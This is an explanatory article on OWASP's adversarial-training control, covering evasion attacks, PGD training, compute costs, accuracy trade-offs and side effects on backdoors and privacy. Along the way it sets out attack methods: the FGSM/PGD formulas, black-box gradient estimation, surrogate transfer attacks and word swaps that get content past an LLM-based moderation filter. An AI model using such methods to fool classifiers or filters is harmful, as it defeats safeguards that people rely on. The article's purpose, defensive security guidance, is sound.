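# Adversarial training against evasion: the OWASP AI Exchange control #TRAINADVERSARIAL

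## What the control says and which attack it addresses

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Engineers slightly alter inputs that the model handles correctly until it gets them wrong, then train it on the altered inputs paired with the right answers. The method was developed in research on image classifiers during the 2010s. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation for software security) now lists it as #TRAINADVERSARIAL in the AI Exchange, a free online guide to securing AI systems.

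The Exchange lists threats to AI systems and, under each threat, the measures, called controls, that lower the risk. OWASP's *AI Exchange* home page gives its length as 383 pages. Rob van der Veer of the Dutch firm Software Improvement Group founded the project in 2022 and leads it with Aruneesh Salhotra and Behnaz Karimi. His firm donated the first framework of threats and controls, according to OWASP's *Connect with us*. OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* explains that the text is in a GitHub repository, where anyone can propose an edit, and that a group of more than 170 selected authors maintains it. OWASP also thanks 83 contributors by name, including Sean Oesch of Oak Ridge National Laboratory for adversarial training and Niklas Bunzel of the Fraunhofer institute for work on evasion. Because the authors revise the text continuously, citations of a control should include the access date.

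A control entry opens with a category and a permanent link. Below these come a description, usually some advice on implementation, and lists of literature and standards. The category here is "development-time AI engineer control for input threats", which means that the people who build the model apply it before deployment, against attacks that arrive through the model's input. (The current page spells the name #TRAIN ADVERSARIAL, with a space.)

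### Evasion, and who can carry it out

#TRAINADVERSARIAL addresses evasion, which OWASP's *2. Input threats* defines as crafting input that misleads an AI system into doing its task incorrectly. Suppose someone puts a few stickers on a traffic sign. A human driver still reads it correctly, but the model in an autonomous car mistakes it for a different sign. The model classifies unaltered signs correctly, so a test on ordinary data would not reveal the weakness. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong.

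Training or testing a model against "slightly" altered inputs requires a number for how large the change can be. This number is the perturbation budget, ε, the largest change that researchers assume the attacker will make. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the condition is ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change. A value of ε means very little unless the norm is also given. Under the maximum norm, ε caps the change to any single value, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value in an image by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Under the Euclidean norm, ε caps the change over the image as a whole, and the attacker may concentrate it on a few pixels.

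OWASP distinguishes faint noise across the whole input from a patch, which is a visible but innocent-looking change in one spot. A patch such as a sticker alters a small number of pixels drastically, so it exceeds a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 even though it would not look suspicious to a passer-by. A model trained only on faint noise has therefore not been trained against the traffic-sign example that introduces the threat.

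What an attacker can do also depends on what the attacker knows. With the model's architecture and weights in hand (OWASP speaks of perfect knowledge, others of a white-box attack), the attacker can compute which changes do most harm. OWASP gives the formula of an early method, the Fast Gradient Sign Method:

p = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, l))

Here J measures how wrong the model's answer is for an image x with the correct label l, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value makes the answer worse. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, not its size, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε in the harmful direction. If ε is 8/255, a pixel at 120 goes to 112 or 128. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack the control names, takes several smaller steps of this kind and keeps each pixel's total change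 within ε.

An attacker with zero knowledge of the model can only send inputs, read outputs and search by trial and error. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of two nearly identical inputs. A label alone gives the attacker less information to guide the search. OWASP estimates that a zero-knowledge attacker needs thousands of queries, and that one with full knowledge needs roughly a tenth as many. An attacker with partial knowledge might know the architecture or the training data but not the gradients.

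In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares adversarial examples on a surrogate model, without querying the target, and then presents them to the real system. The surrogate may be another supplier's model for the same task, a model the attacker trained, or a stolen or downloaded copy of the target. The attack is more likely to succeed if the surrogate closely resembles the target, though OWASP notes that examples from simpler surrogates also tend to transfer. For transfer attacks, OWASP excludes rate limiting, detecting suspicious series of inputs and hiding confidence scores, since these hinder only a search on the target itself. It keeps adversarial training, which changes the model that receives the finished examples. That is probably the best argument for accepting the drawbacks of adversarial training, though it doesn't appear in the control's text.

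### Where evasion ends and prompt injection begins

OWASP distinguishes evasion, which misleads a model through data, from prompt injection, which gives a model manipulative instructions. A large language model can be the target of either attack. In one of OWASP's examples of evasion, an attacker changes a few words in an offensive message to get it past a public forum's filter, which uses a language model. The filter's task is to classify posts as acceptable or not, and the changed words cause it to misclassify this one without giving it any instructions. If the attacker had added a line ordering the filter to approve the post, that would count as prompt injection.

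In its guidance on risk analysis, OWASP likewise advises considering evasion wherever a model, generative or not, performs a classification task such as spotting spam or fraud. A team that runs a language model as a moderation filter therefore has reason to consider #TRAINADVERSARIAL. A team worried about users persuading a chatbot to break its rules should start with the controls for prompt injection. The moderation team will have to define its own perturbation budget, since a cap on changes to pixel values has no direct counterpart in text. It might limit the number of changed words, or require that the message still mean the same thing to a human reader.

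### The text of the control

To apply #TRAINADVERSARIAL, an engineer first chooses one or more attack methods. The entry's example is PGD, as Aleksander Madry and colleagues used it for training. The engineer generates adversarial examples with those methods, adds them to the training set with the correct output, and trains the model on them. In its overview of evasion controls, OWASP describes this as correcting the model's decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible inputs where the answer switches from one class to another. An adversarial example lies close to a correctly handled input but on the wrong side of that surface, and training on it with the right label pushes the surface back. OWASP also says the model learns to rely less on subtle patterns in the data that a small perturbation can disturb.

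The authors then list four drawbacks:

- Generating the examples adds significant training overhead.
- The method does not scale well with the complexity of the model or the dimension of the input. A large photograph has far more values to perturb than a thumbnail.
- It can lead to overfitting, where a model does well on the examples it trained on and worse on fresh ones.
- The gain may not generalise well to new attack methods.

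OWASP gives no figures for any of them. The fourth matters most to someone judging a finished model, because the engineer chose the attacks in advance, and a good score against those attacks is weak evidence of how the model would handle any other.

The entry's text doesn't mention a fifth drawback, the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. The subject appears only in the reference list, which includes *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) by Tsipras, Santurkar, Engstrom and colleagues. The omission is odd because, a few lines further down the page, OWASP warns that distorting inputs, a neighbouring control, can reduce a model's correctness. OWASP's overview also cautions that many controls are expensive and can affect correctness, and that those that change the learning process call for particular care. That caution covers adversarial training, but a reader who follows a direct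 link to the control will not see it.

The control's wording was plainer and more confident in May 2024, when OWASP's page was titled *2. Threats through use*, than in the August 2026 copy, titled *2. Input threats*.

| | May 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Robustness against evasion | Robustness against evasion "and/or data poisoning" |
| Attacks for training | The same as for an evasion attack, none named | One or more methods fixed in advance, with PGD as the example |
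| Effect on the model | "generalizes better" | "may be able to generalize better" |
| Drawbacks | Four | The same four |
| Literature | Five works | The same five, plus Tsipras and colleagues |

OWASP changed the wording sometime between August 2025, when its PDF edition still had the old version, and May 2026, when its *2. Input threats* had the new one. The current page keeps the August 2025 wording for this control.

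The 2024 text presented better generalisation as a plain result of the training, which would have made the control attractive even to a team that didn't expect attacks. The current wording, "may be able to", is an improvement because it makes this only a possibility, but the text cites a paper whose title suggests the opposite. The text does not reconcile the two, so the control is not good evidence that adversarial training improves a model on ordinary data.

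The claim that adversarial training helps against data poisoning deserves more suspicion. Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The 2024 text said only that poisoned data may introduce similar subtle patterns. The claim was not new to the Exchange, though, since its table of threats and controls already listed adversarial training against poisoning in OWASP's 2025 edition. OWASP's argument is narrow: attackers can use adversarial examples as poison, and training on such examples mitigates the risk in those cases. This doesn't show that it helps against other kinds of poison, such as a visible patch that acts as a hidden trigger. OWASP draws this distinction when discussing input distortion, and none of the six works cited for adversarial training has poisoning in its title. It seems safer to treat the control as one against evasion.

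### Its neighbours, and what the entry leaves open

OWASP does not present adversarial training as sufficient alone, and several other controls address evasion. The broadest, #EVASION ROBUST MODEL, covers design and training choices that keep small input changes from causing large output changes. Adversarial training is one option it lists, alongside added noise, regularisation and more training samples in weak regions. #ADVERSARIAL ROBUST DISTILLATION trains a second model on the softened outputs of the first, though OWASP warns that researchers have questioned its effectiveness. Once the system is running, #INPUT DISTORTION adds noise, smoothing or compression to try to disrupt carefully tuned perturbations, and #EVASION INPUT HANDLING is meant to detect individual adversarial inputs. OWASP acknowledges that looking for merely unusual inputs (#ANOMALOUS INPUT HANDLING) is often ineffective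 against evasion, because adversarial examples are designed to resemble normal data. The remaining controls restrict or monitor access to the model, or limit the harm from wrong outputs.

Some of these entries are much more detailed. The one for #RATE LIMIT, which caps how often a user may query a model, has headings for its objective, applicability, risk-reduction guidance and limitations. OWASP lists systems for which a cap may be unsuitable, such as emergency dispatch, and shows how to estimate the benefit by counting the queries an attack needs and calculating the delay. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours, or a week. A risk manager can challenge that estimate or adjust the cap to change the delay.

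#TRAINADVERSARIAL offers no such calculation. It has no section on when to apply the control and none on how much risk it removes, and it gives no perturbation budget, no threshold that a trained model should reach and no test to run afterwards. Parts of the gap can be filled from elsewhere in the Exchange. OWASP's risk analysis asks whether an attacker would gain anything from fooling the model, and contrasts the spammer, who plainly would, with a patient who sends in a photograph for a skin diagnosis and normally has no interest in a wrong answer. The same guidance recommends tuning a control's parameters by testing them in simulation. For the testing itself, OWASP points under #EVASION ROBUST MODEL to three software tools: IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, CleverHans and Foolbox.

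The entry sets no numerical requirements for the training. One team might train on a single-step attack with barely perceptible changes, another on many-step PGD with a perturbation budget several times larger, and both could truthfully report applying the control. An auditor would need the norm, ε, the number of steps and the accuracy before and after training to tell them apart, but the entry requires only that the team choose its attack methods beforehand.

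## Deciding on adversarial training, carrying it out and paying for it

Because adversarial training changes a model's weights, only someone who can train or fine-tune the model can apply it. They also need labelled data and access to the model's gradients. A bank that builds its own fraud classifier has both. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't access the gradients and can only ask which attacks and perturbation budget the supplier trained against. Some suppliers do accept examples for fine-tuning without releasing the weights. A customer could upload adversarial examples made on another model, but this is a weak form of adversarial training because the examples don't adapt as the supplier's model changes.

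Adversarial training also makes sense only if an attacker has something to gain. OWASP contrasts a spammer, who has a reason to fool a spam filter, with a skin patient, who has no reason to fool a diagnostic model. When the motive is less clear, a team should ask whether a cheaper control would be enough, bearing in mind that a cap on queries won't stop a transfer attack.

Adversarial training helps against transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares adversarial images on a surrogate model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used PGD to train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 86.0% on adversarial images prepared on a copy that had only had ordinary training,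 64.2% when the surrogate was a second copy with the same adversarial training, and 45.8% under a direct attack with full knowledge of the network. Current transfer attacks are probably stronger than those of 2017, but the results suggest that the choice of surrogate matters a great deal and that a team should keep its hardened model from leaking.

### Side effects on poisoning and privacy

OWASP's narrow claim about data poisoning has some support. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) proposes adversarial training against "delusive" attacks, in which someone alters training data so that the model performs badly. Backdoor attacks are different. The attacker plants a trigger, such as a small sticker, in some training images so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears.

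Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, put a sticker on 5% of the training images, all from one class and all correctly labelled. They trained one network normally and another with PGD adversarial training, then measured how often the sticker made the network assign a test image to that class. Adversarial training raised the sticker's success rate from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They attribute this to adversarial training pushing a model towards bold, visible features such as the sticker. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) considered the idea of a general trade-off potentially misleading, and preferred the narrower finding that robust models more readily learn triggers consistent with a class.

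How well adversarial training works against backdoors depends heavily on the type of perturbation used. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested a small checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10. Training with a maximum-norm budget of 12/255 left the backdoor working every time. A budget of 16/255 nearly eliminated it, but accuracy on clean images dropped to about 70%. Training instead on images with slightly displaced pixels cut the backdoor's success rate to 3%, with an accuracy of 84%. Against a faint trigger blended across the whole image, displacement worked poorly, but maximum-norm training at just 4/255 cut the success rate from 98% to 5%. A defender doesn't normally know which trigger to expect. Training on both types of perturbation held the average success rate over seven backdoors to 2.4%, but clean accuracy was 81.6%,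 compared with 94.4% without a defence. A team that has run ordinary PGD training therefore can't claim protection against backdoors, and if its data comes from the open web, it may have made one kind worse.

Adversarial training can also weaken privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone works out whether a particular record was in the training data, which for a hospital's model could reveal that a person was a patient there. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) gave the attacker an even mix of training and test images, so that guessing would be right half the time. On CIFAR-10, the attacker was right 57.4% of the time for an ordinary network and 75.7% for one trained with PGD. Adversarial training makes predictions stable around the training images, but much of that stability doesn't carry over to new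 ones. The PGD-trained network withstood attacks on 96% of training images but only 47% of test images. An attacker can therefore look for signs that an image was in the training data by perturbing it and checking whether the model stays confident. Hiding confidence scores makes this harder, though OWASP warns that it doesn't fully stop membership inference from labels alone.

More recent work extends the concern to other attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites evidence that adversarially trained models are often easier to copy through their outputs. That would be a problem for a team worried about transfer attacks, because an attacker can use a good copy as a surrogate. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) studies attackers who have a face classifier's weights and try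 to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. For one adversarially trained network, the classifier usually used to score these attacks identified the right person in 43% of the reconstructions. An adversarially trained scoring classifier identified the right person in 90% of the same images. With better attacks and the second scoring classifier, leakage correlated fairly strongly with robustness across 13 training conditions. This is a correlation in face recognition, but anyone planning to release a hardened model trained on personal data should test for leakage first.

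### Choosing the attack and the budget

Mądry and colleagues write the aim of adversarial training as a single objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

J is the loss, as before, y is the correct label, and E is the average over the data. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the model's answer worst, within the set S of changes that the chosen budget allows. In the outer part, the engineer looks for the weights θ that keep this worst loss low.

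For images, S is usually a maximum-norm budget. Researchers commonly use 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 or 4/255 on ImageNet, but these values are conventions more than estimates of what a real attacker would do.

Fraud records and malware need a different S. A fraudster can split a payment into smaller ones but can't make a new account five years old. A malware author can append unused bytes to a file almost without limit, but deleting code may stop the program from working. S should therefore hold some features fixed, let others only increase, and keep integer features as integers. A uniform ε of 0.1 on every scaled feature would train the model against records that no one can produce and leave out large changes that attackers can make easily. Text also needs its own operations. For models that score text, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined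 PGD with gradient-guided swaps of tokens (words or pieces of words), injected text and simpler manipulations.

With S settled, the engineer needs a method for the inner problem. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes its one full-sized step of ε. PGD repeats a smaller step of size α, recomputing the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Π stands for projection, which moves any result outside the allowed set back to the nearest allowed point. For the fraud record, this would include resetting the account's age. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget and took 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Together, these steps can cover 14/255, which is enough to reach the edge of an 8/255 budget from most starting points.

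They preferred PGD because networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. When they restarted PGD 100,000 times around the same image, the final losses were close together. From this they conjectured that a model that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The evidence comes from experiments on two small image datasets and applies only within the chosen S.

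### Why the examples must be fresh

At every training update, Mądry and colleagues took a batch of ordinary examples, attacked them using the current weights, and trained on the altered versions with the correct labels. When an image came up again, they attacked it again from a new random start. This is more demanding than generating one batch of adversarial examples, adding it to the training set and training as usual, which is how the control's wording could be read.

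As an example, a linear classifier has weights (2, −1) and no bias, and it answers +1 when the score is positive. The input (0.3, 0.4) has the correct label +1 and scores 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the answer is right. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.1 does the most harm by lowering the first and raising the second. This gives (0.2, 0.5) and a score of −0.1, so the answer is now wrong.

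The engineer trains on (0.2, 0.5) with the label +1. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)) for this label, and a learning rate of 1, one update adds about 0.525 times the input to the weights, which become roughly (2.105, −0.738). The same attack now leaves a score of about +0.05, so the model classifies even the worst allowed version correctly. An ordinary update on the unaltered input would also have helped, but it would have raised the worst-case score to only about +0.02.

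Suppose the engineer keeps training on the stored example (0.2, 0.5). At the fifth update the second weight turns positive. The attacker now does more harm by lowering the second feature, and the worst input becomes (0.2, 0.3), which the stored batch doesn't contain. The toy classifier still classifies that input correctly. But a deep network has millions of weights and its gradients change direction far more easily, so stored examples become outdated sooner and can leave serious gaps in the training.

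The transfer results above also support this. Examples made on an ordinary network lowered the hardened network's accuracy by only 1.3 points. A batch generated once, before training starts, has a similar limitation, because training on the old examples improves the model little once it has become somewhat robust. Mądry and colleagues also note that PGD reliably defeats networks trained on examples taken from other models. An auditor should therefore ask when the team generated its examples as well as how.

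### Counting the compute

Generating fresh adversarial examples during training takes a lot of computation. Ordinary training makes one gradient pass (one run forward through the network and one back) per update. An attack of K steps adds K passes, so each update needs about K + 1. If the number of updates stays the same and gradient passes take up nearly all the time, a 10-hour training run would take about 110 hours with K = 10, about 80 with Mądry and colleagues' 7 steps, and about 20 with a single step.

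Adversarial training may also require a larger model, in which case the multiplier applies to a larger amount of training compute. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned only to give the same answer for every image, and the CIFAR-10 network they used for their main results was ten times wider than the standard version.

"Free" adversarial training reduces computation by getting two gradients from each backward pass, one for the weights and one for the input. The engineer updates both, replays the same batch several times and runs fewer rounds overall. "Fast" adversarial training uses a single FGSM step that starts from a random point within the budget. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that this method reached 45% robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still gets right under a stated attack and budget,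 on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes, where free training had needed 10 hours. On ImageNet, with a smaller budget, the fast method took 12 hours and free training took 50. Part of the speedup came from general techniques for faster training, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the single step.

Pan and Yao (2026) reran more than twenty methods in *FastAT Benchmark* with the same networks, data and schedule. The table gives minutes on a GPU and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

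| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 116 min, 44.3% | 476 min, 17.0% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 117 min, 50.5% | 476 min, 19.8% |
| Free | 33 min, 44.3% | 138 min, 13.5% |
| FGSM | 33 min, 37.3% | 135 min, 14.9% |
| FGSM with random start | 32 min, 43.1% | 135 min, 16.3% |
| LIET (an improved single-step method) | 43 min, 50.0% | 191 min, 19.9% |

The second row is the fairer reference because Pan and Yao also average the weights over the course of training for the faster methods. Compared with that row, the simple shortcuts lose 6 to 13 points on CIFAR-10, while LIET loses almost nothing and takes well under half the time. Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET, so an independent replication would be welcome. Some other methods save time but use much more memory. One needed 21 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, where PGD needed under 5 GB.

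### Sudden collapse under single-step training

Single-step training can fail in a way that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through a normal-looking run, the model loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the FGSM examples it trains on. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a fall in robust accuracy from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (a single pass through the training data). Saving the model more often showed that most of the fall happened over about 75 batches.

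The usual training log doesn't reveal this collapse. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80% as robustness collapsed. A weak test was misleading, since PGD with three steps showed robust accuracy rising to 86%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from a healthy average to their collapsed state. Along that path, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by about three quarters. Because the loss changes so little, minimizing it doesn't push training to reverse the collapse.

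Other researchers explain the failure differently. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the single-step perturbation as a kind of backdoor trigger that the model learns to recognise. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the failure to the model forgetting features that several classes share. These explanations may well be compatible, and an engineer can act without choosing between them.

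The basic precaution against collapse is to run PGD with at least ten steps on held-out images after every epoch and keep the best saved version. Pan and Yao do this, which is why plain FGSM still scores 37.3% in the table despite being prone to collapse. A random start makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. With one, FGSM's CIFAR-10 score still had a standard deviation of more than 5 points over three runs. *SORA* (2026) groups many of the later fixes into those that add randomness and those that adapt the size of the attack step. Pan's remedy is to keep a running average of the weights and return to it whenever held-out robustness drops sharply. With this remedy, a base method that had collapsed in half its CIFAR-10 runs did not collapse in any of them. The reset fails with plain FGSM training because the average drifts too.

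### Cost at scale

Most of these figures come from small images, and *Generalist++* (2025) still describes large-scale use as limited by the computation required. Its ImageNet experiments used 3 PGD steps instead of 10. By the pass count above, that reduces the multiplier from 11 to 4 but weakens the attack used during training.

The computing time for adversarial training can rise steeply with model size. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports adversarial training of two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The smaller version took about 10 hours on one A100 GPU. The larger has only a few times as many parameters but took about 6 days on four A100s, or about 576 GPU-hours. Writing the detailed image captions for the training took up to another 480 GPU-hours.

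Fine-tuning an existing model makes adversarial training feasible for much larger systems, again with a weaker attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes hardening a 20-billion-parameter vision-language model on a single machine with four H100 GPUs. To keep this manageable, the researchers used batches of 24 images and 2 PGD steps of 2/255 each. These steps can move a pixel at most 4/255 from its starting point, but the run behind the main result had a budget (ε) of 12/255. Reporting only ε would therefore make the training look considerably more thorough than it was.

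For text models, the compute needed for training depends on the task as much as on model size. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, a reranker (a model that reorders search results) with 0.6 billion parameters took about 160 H100-hours to train. A reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, took about 36 H100-hours despite having 3 billion parameters. Testing adds to the total. The heaviest attack on the reward models, a search of up to 512 token-swap steps, took roughly 24 hours on an H100 for each model.

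## Measuring what was gained and what was lost

To judge a hardened model, a reviewer needs its clean accuracy, its robust accuracy under a stated attack and budget, and the clean accuracy of the same network after ordinary training. Suppliers and researchers often leave out the last figure, and without it a buyer who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether hardening lowered it by 2 points or 10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 hardened image classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture. The hardened classifiers' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 (a similar set of photographs with 100 classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons use a related architecture because Bunzel found no published figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap is 14 points.

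Robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, attacked two versions of a CIFAR-10 network with a maximum-norm budget of about 8/255. The more strongly hardened version scored 56.6% under 20-step PGD and the milder one 49.1%. In their run of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the scores were 81.2% and 84.0% respectively. A reviewer who saw only the Carlini-Wagner scores would have chosen the less robust model. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, since a better attack within the same budget can only lower it.

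Small test sets make accuracy measurements noisy. With 1,000 images, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so a one-point improvement is weak evidence of a real gain.

### Why clean accuracy falls

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a simple task in which some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

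With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak features. An attacker who can shift every feature by ε = 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is then right about 0.1% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

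Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this. If the strong feature is right with probability p and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The limit arises because the attacker can make the weak features look as if they came from the opposite class. An attacked input with a correct strong feature then looks just like an unattacked input from the opposite class with a wrong strong feature. The classifier must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. The first case makes up 95% of attacked inputs and the second makes up 5% of unattacked ones, and the ratio between them is the factor of 19.

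The proof shows that the conflict between accuracy and robustness can lie in the data, in which case neither more data nor a better training method would remove it. It doesn't show that photographs or fraud records have this structure. To the objection that people seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly, Tsipras and colleagues reply that current models may still get part of their accuracy from fragile features, and lose that part when training stops them from using those features.

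Their experiments are also relevant to OWASP's remark that a hardened model "may be able to generalize better". Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, but with more examples the benefit shrank and then became a loss. The loss remained when they mixed ordinary examples into each batch, as the control's wording suggests. A team with plenty of data can therefore expect clean accuracy to fall.

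### Adjusting the trade-off, and shrinking it

Zhang and colleagues' response was to make the trade-off adjustable. They split robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. For Mądry and colleagues' network under direct attack, the two parts were 12.7% and 41.5%. Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

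min over θ of E[ J(f(x), y) + β · max J(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output, and J measures how far it is from the correct label or from the output for the altered input x′. The term with β penalises the model for changing its answer under attack, and the engineer chooses β (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ). Their CIFAR-10 results with a small network, under 20-step PGD, were:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
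|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4 points and raises robustness by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5 points but raises robustness by only 6. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of β, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

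More data and larger models can improve both clean and robust accuracy. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 and used it to produce up to 50 million extra training images. Their largest network reached 93.3% clean and 70.7% robust accuracy. The previous best without outside data, which used the same architecture and an older generator, reached 88.7% and 66.1%. This shows that much of the accuracy lost in earlier models was avoidable. It doesn't refute Tsipras and colleagues, because an ordinary network might also gain from the extra images.

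Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took the same approach further and reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. From hundreds of training runs, they predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance with existing methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs.

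They then examined the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them, and for 727 of the images, too few of the answers matched the original label for it to count as valid. Some of these images showed no clear object, and others seemed to show an object of a different class. Without those 727 images, the model's robust accuracy was 79.5%. The sample of three people from the same laboratory is small, but the result suggests that 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target at a budget of 8/255.

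The main public record is RobustBench, a leaderboard for robust image classifiers. When Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026, its newest entry dated from 2024. The scores below are the best listed at the time of the survey, and better unlisted models may well exist.

| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
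| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates the loss from hardening because the best ordinary models often have stronger architectures. But it does show what a buyer who doesn't expect attacks would give up by choosing a hardened model.

### When hardening pays

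Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many inputs are attacks and how much each error costs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a standard model scores 95% on clean inputs and 0% under attack, while the hardened version scores 87% and 45%. Hardening costs 8 points on clean inputs and gains 45 on attacked ones. If a is the share of inputs that are attacks and an error under attack costs c times as much as an ordinary error, the two models are equally good when

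8 · (1 − a) = 45 · c · a, or a = 8 / (8 + 45c)

If all errors are equally harmful, c is 1 and the break-even share is 8/53, or about 15%. Few systems face that many attacks. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful, the share falls to 8/458, or about 1.7%.

The same calculation can help an engineer choose β. With the TRADES figures above, and if errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally harmful, raising β from 0.1 to 1 is worthwhile once about 19% of inputs are attacks. Raising it from 1 to 5 is worthwhile only once about 47% are.

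Two of the assumptions need checking. The 0% and 45% apply to attackers with full knowledge of the model, and weaker attackers would do less damage to both versions. The calculation also counts each attack separately, while a real attacker may need only one success. If an attacker tries five different inputs and the outcomes are independent, the hardened model stops all five only about 2% of the time (0.45⁵). For a malware filter, where one missed file may be enough, 45% robust accuracy could be worth much less than the formula suggests, unless other controls limit the number of attempts.

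### Robustness can fall late in training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured the overfitting that OWASP warns of. When they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images was still decreasing. On ImageNet, further training of publicly released models reduced robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%. This decline is more gradual than the sudden collapse under single-step training, and it also affects PGD and TRADES.

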